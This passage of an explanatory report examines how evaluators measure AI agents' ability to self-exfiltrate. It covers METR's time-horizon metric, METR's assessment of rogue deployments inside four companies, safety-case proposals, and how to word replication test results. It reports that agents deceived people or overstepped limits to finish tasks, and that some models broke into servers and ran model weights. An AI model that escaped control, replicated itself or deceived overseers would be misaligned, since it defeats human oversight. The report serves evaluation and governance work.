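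Instead of testing replication, an evaluator can measure how long a task an agent can complete. METR calls this measure the time horizon, and the interviewer Robert Wiblin describes METR's graph of it as "the single most watched measure of AI progress". METR times skilled people on a varied set of tasks, mostly in software, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its basic form, the curve is

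P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of four hours therefore means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take people four hours. It does not mean that the agent itself can work for only four hours.

A time horizon reflects performance on many kinds of work, so a model's familiarity with one popular inference server has little effect on it. It also provides some evidence about sustained effort, which a short deployment task does not. But the tasks need not involve copying or running a model, so in that respect a time horizon is an even more distant substitute for weight theft.

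Once agents pass nearly every task, the results also give little evidence of the task length at which success would fall to 50%. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated digest of METR's work, gives the agents' horizon as more than two days and indicates that they had saturated the current version of the test.

Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and an agent passes 80% of them. Solving the equation for the horizon gives h = 16 × 4^(1/β), which is 32 hours if β is 2, 64 hours if β is 1, and 256 hours if β is 0.5. The same result is compatible with a horizon of four working days and with one of more than six working weeks. The evaluator would normally estimate β from the shorter tasks, but if the agent passes almost all of those, the results give little information about β.

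Longer tasks can postpone the problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks, but METR found them significantly weaker at work that requires strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating what an opponent will do. Weight theft depends on those abilities, so a long time horizon on software projects could make an agent look more capable of theft than it is.

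### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using agents internally, rather than giving one model one task. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, along with information about how staff used and monitored them.

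The report assesses the risk of a rogue deployment, a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This is close to the claim that agents could run without authorisation inside a developer's own systems. METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity:

- For means, METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies about real use, and public evidence about what agents had and had not done.
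- For motive, it studied real incidents, 44 of them by URIBurner's count, and considered how far each agent had exceeded its instructions and whether it had hidden this. METR gave little weight to artificial tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave.
- For opportunity, it asked whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards that each company had in place.

A deployment task tests only a small part of the means an AI would need to exfiltrate itself. It doesn't test motive, because the evaluator tells the agent what to do, or real opportunity, because the evaluator supplies the machine.

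METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its reassuring findings may be out of date. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

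The finding about motive needs careful wording. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to appear to have finished, but METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Wiblin summarizes the finding by saying that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments in pursuit of their own independent goals. This omits METR's "plausibly" and suggests a kind of ambition that METR had not observed in real use.

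METR discloses that its independence was limited. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and companies could redact what they had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider important to the conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, though they had often had that right in METR's earlier work.

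A broad assessment of this kind depends heavily on judgement, and another group could weigh the same evidence differently. It is still a better basis for decisions about a company's agents than a deployment score, because it considers the defences that would determine whether an attempt succeeded.

### Declare the assumptions, justify them or halt

Barnett and Thiergart think regulators should require developers to list the assumptions behind any safety argument based on evaluations, and to justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them unless doing so would help attackers. If the evaluations showed unacceptable danger, or the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop.

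To argue from a model's failure on the deployment task that it cannot exfiltrate itself, a developer would have to defend at least three assumptions: that the developer has considered every serious way the model could escape, that success on the deployment task is necessary for all of them, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. To draw conclusions about the next model too, the developer would need to show that warning signs appear early enough for someone to notice them. That requires some knowledge of the size of the gap between the ability that serves as a warning and the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities could emerge at once if they share an underlying cause.

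Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and in particular do not see how anyone could show that an evaluator had found the true limit of an autonomous system's abilities. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would probably have to halt most development of leading models. Some people would welcome that, but a government unwilling to go so far might ignore the rule or accept weak justifications.

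A milder rule would keep the declaration but change the penalty. A developer that could not justify an assumption would have to proceed as if the model had the dangerous ability and protect the weights accordingly. Anthropic made a similar commitment in version 2.2 for the abilities that had thresholds. It would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The milder rule only works if adequate safeguards exist. Without them, the developer must again choose between stopping and accepting the risk.

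OpenAI has moved partway towards the proposal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats a safety case as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

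The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for evaluations with internal and external validity. A deployment test would have internal validity if the agent's ability produced the result, rather than a leaked solution or a broken tool, and external validity if the result is informative about behaviour outside the test. Under the Code, developers should also elicit abilities thoroughly enough to match what realistic misusers could achieve. The Code does not provide a test of self-exfiltration, so developers still have to argue that their chosen substitute is valid. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, includes loss of control among its risk tiers, and evidence about replication could be relevant there.

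### Wording the result

Evaluators can prevent many mistakes by reporting whose weights the agent ran and under what conditions. The Palisade study contains examples of all four combinations of pass or fail with the model's own or another model's weights. The table excludes runs in which the agent refused, and a pass means the model succeeded at least once.

| Result | Example | A sentence it permits | A sentence it does not permit |
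|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, own weights | Qwen3.6-27B, 16 of 48 | "When told to, Qwen3.6-27B can break into a poorly defended server with a suitable GPU and run a copy of itself there." | "Qwen3.6-27B could steal its weights from a company that guarded them." |
| Pass, another model's weights | Claude Opus 4.6, 29 of 36 | "Claude Opus 4.6 can break into such a server and get a 119 GB public model running in most attempts." | "Claude Opus 4.6 can replicate itself." |
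| Fail, own weights | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 0 of 25 | "With this scaffold, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B probably copies itself in fewer than 12% of attempts." | "Qwen3.5-35B-A3B cannot replicate itself." |
| Fail, another model's weights | GPT-5, 0 of 47 | "With this scaffold, GPT-5 probably gets the public model running in fewer than 7% of attempts." | "GPT-5 could not escape from OpenAI." |

The percentages for the failures are upper limits with 95% confidence and apply only to the conditions of the test. The sentence about Opus 4.6 refers to running the model because in some trials the agent downloaded the weights instead of copying them.

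If a company is about to publish a model's weights, a pass with those weights is directly relevant, because anyone could soon repeat the test outside the laboratory and the company cannot withdraw the files. For a closed model, a pass with public weights is a reason to begin harder tests, much as Anthropic intended with its checkpoint. A developer whose previous model passed easily can reasonably assume the next one will too, and would learn more by testing whether an agent can reach a decoy file protected by a copy of the developer's real defences.

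A failure with either set of weights is a reason to check the scaffold and look for other routes.

To let readers judge the claim for themselves, a report should disclose:

- the exact claim, and which stages of an escape the test left out;
- whose weights the agent ran, their size, where they were at the start, and whether the agent copied or downloaded them;
- the version of the model, any training to reduce refusals, the scaffold, the prompt and the time limit;
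- everything the evaluator supplied, including hardware, login details and scripts, and any human help during a run;
- the number of runs started, refused, crashed and excluded, with a confidence interval for the success rate;
- how the evaluator confirmed that the right model was running, and how many passes used an unintended route;
- each assumption needed to get from the result to the claim, the evidence for it, and a plain statement where there is none;
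- who conducted the test, who paid for it, and who could edit or withhold the findings;
- which decision depends on the result, and what new model, scaffold or change in the defences would require a new test;
- whether the public version omits anything important, such as details that would help an attacker.
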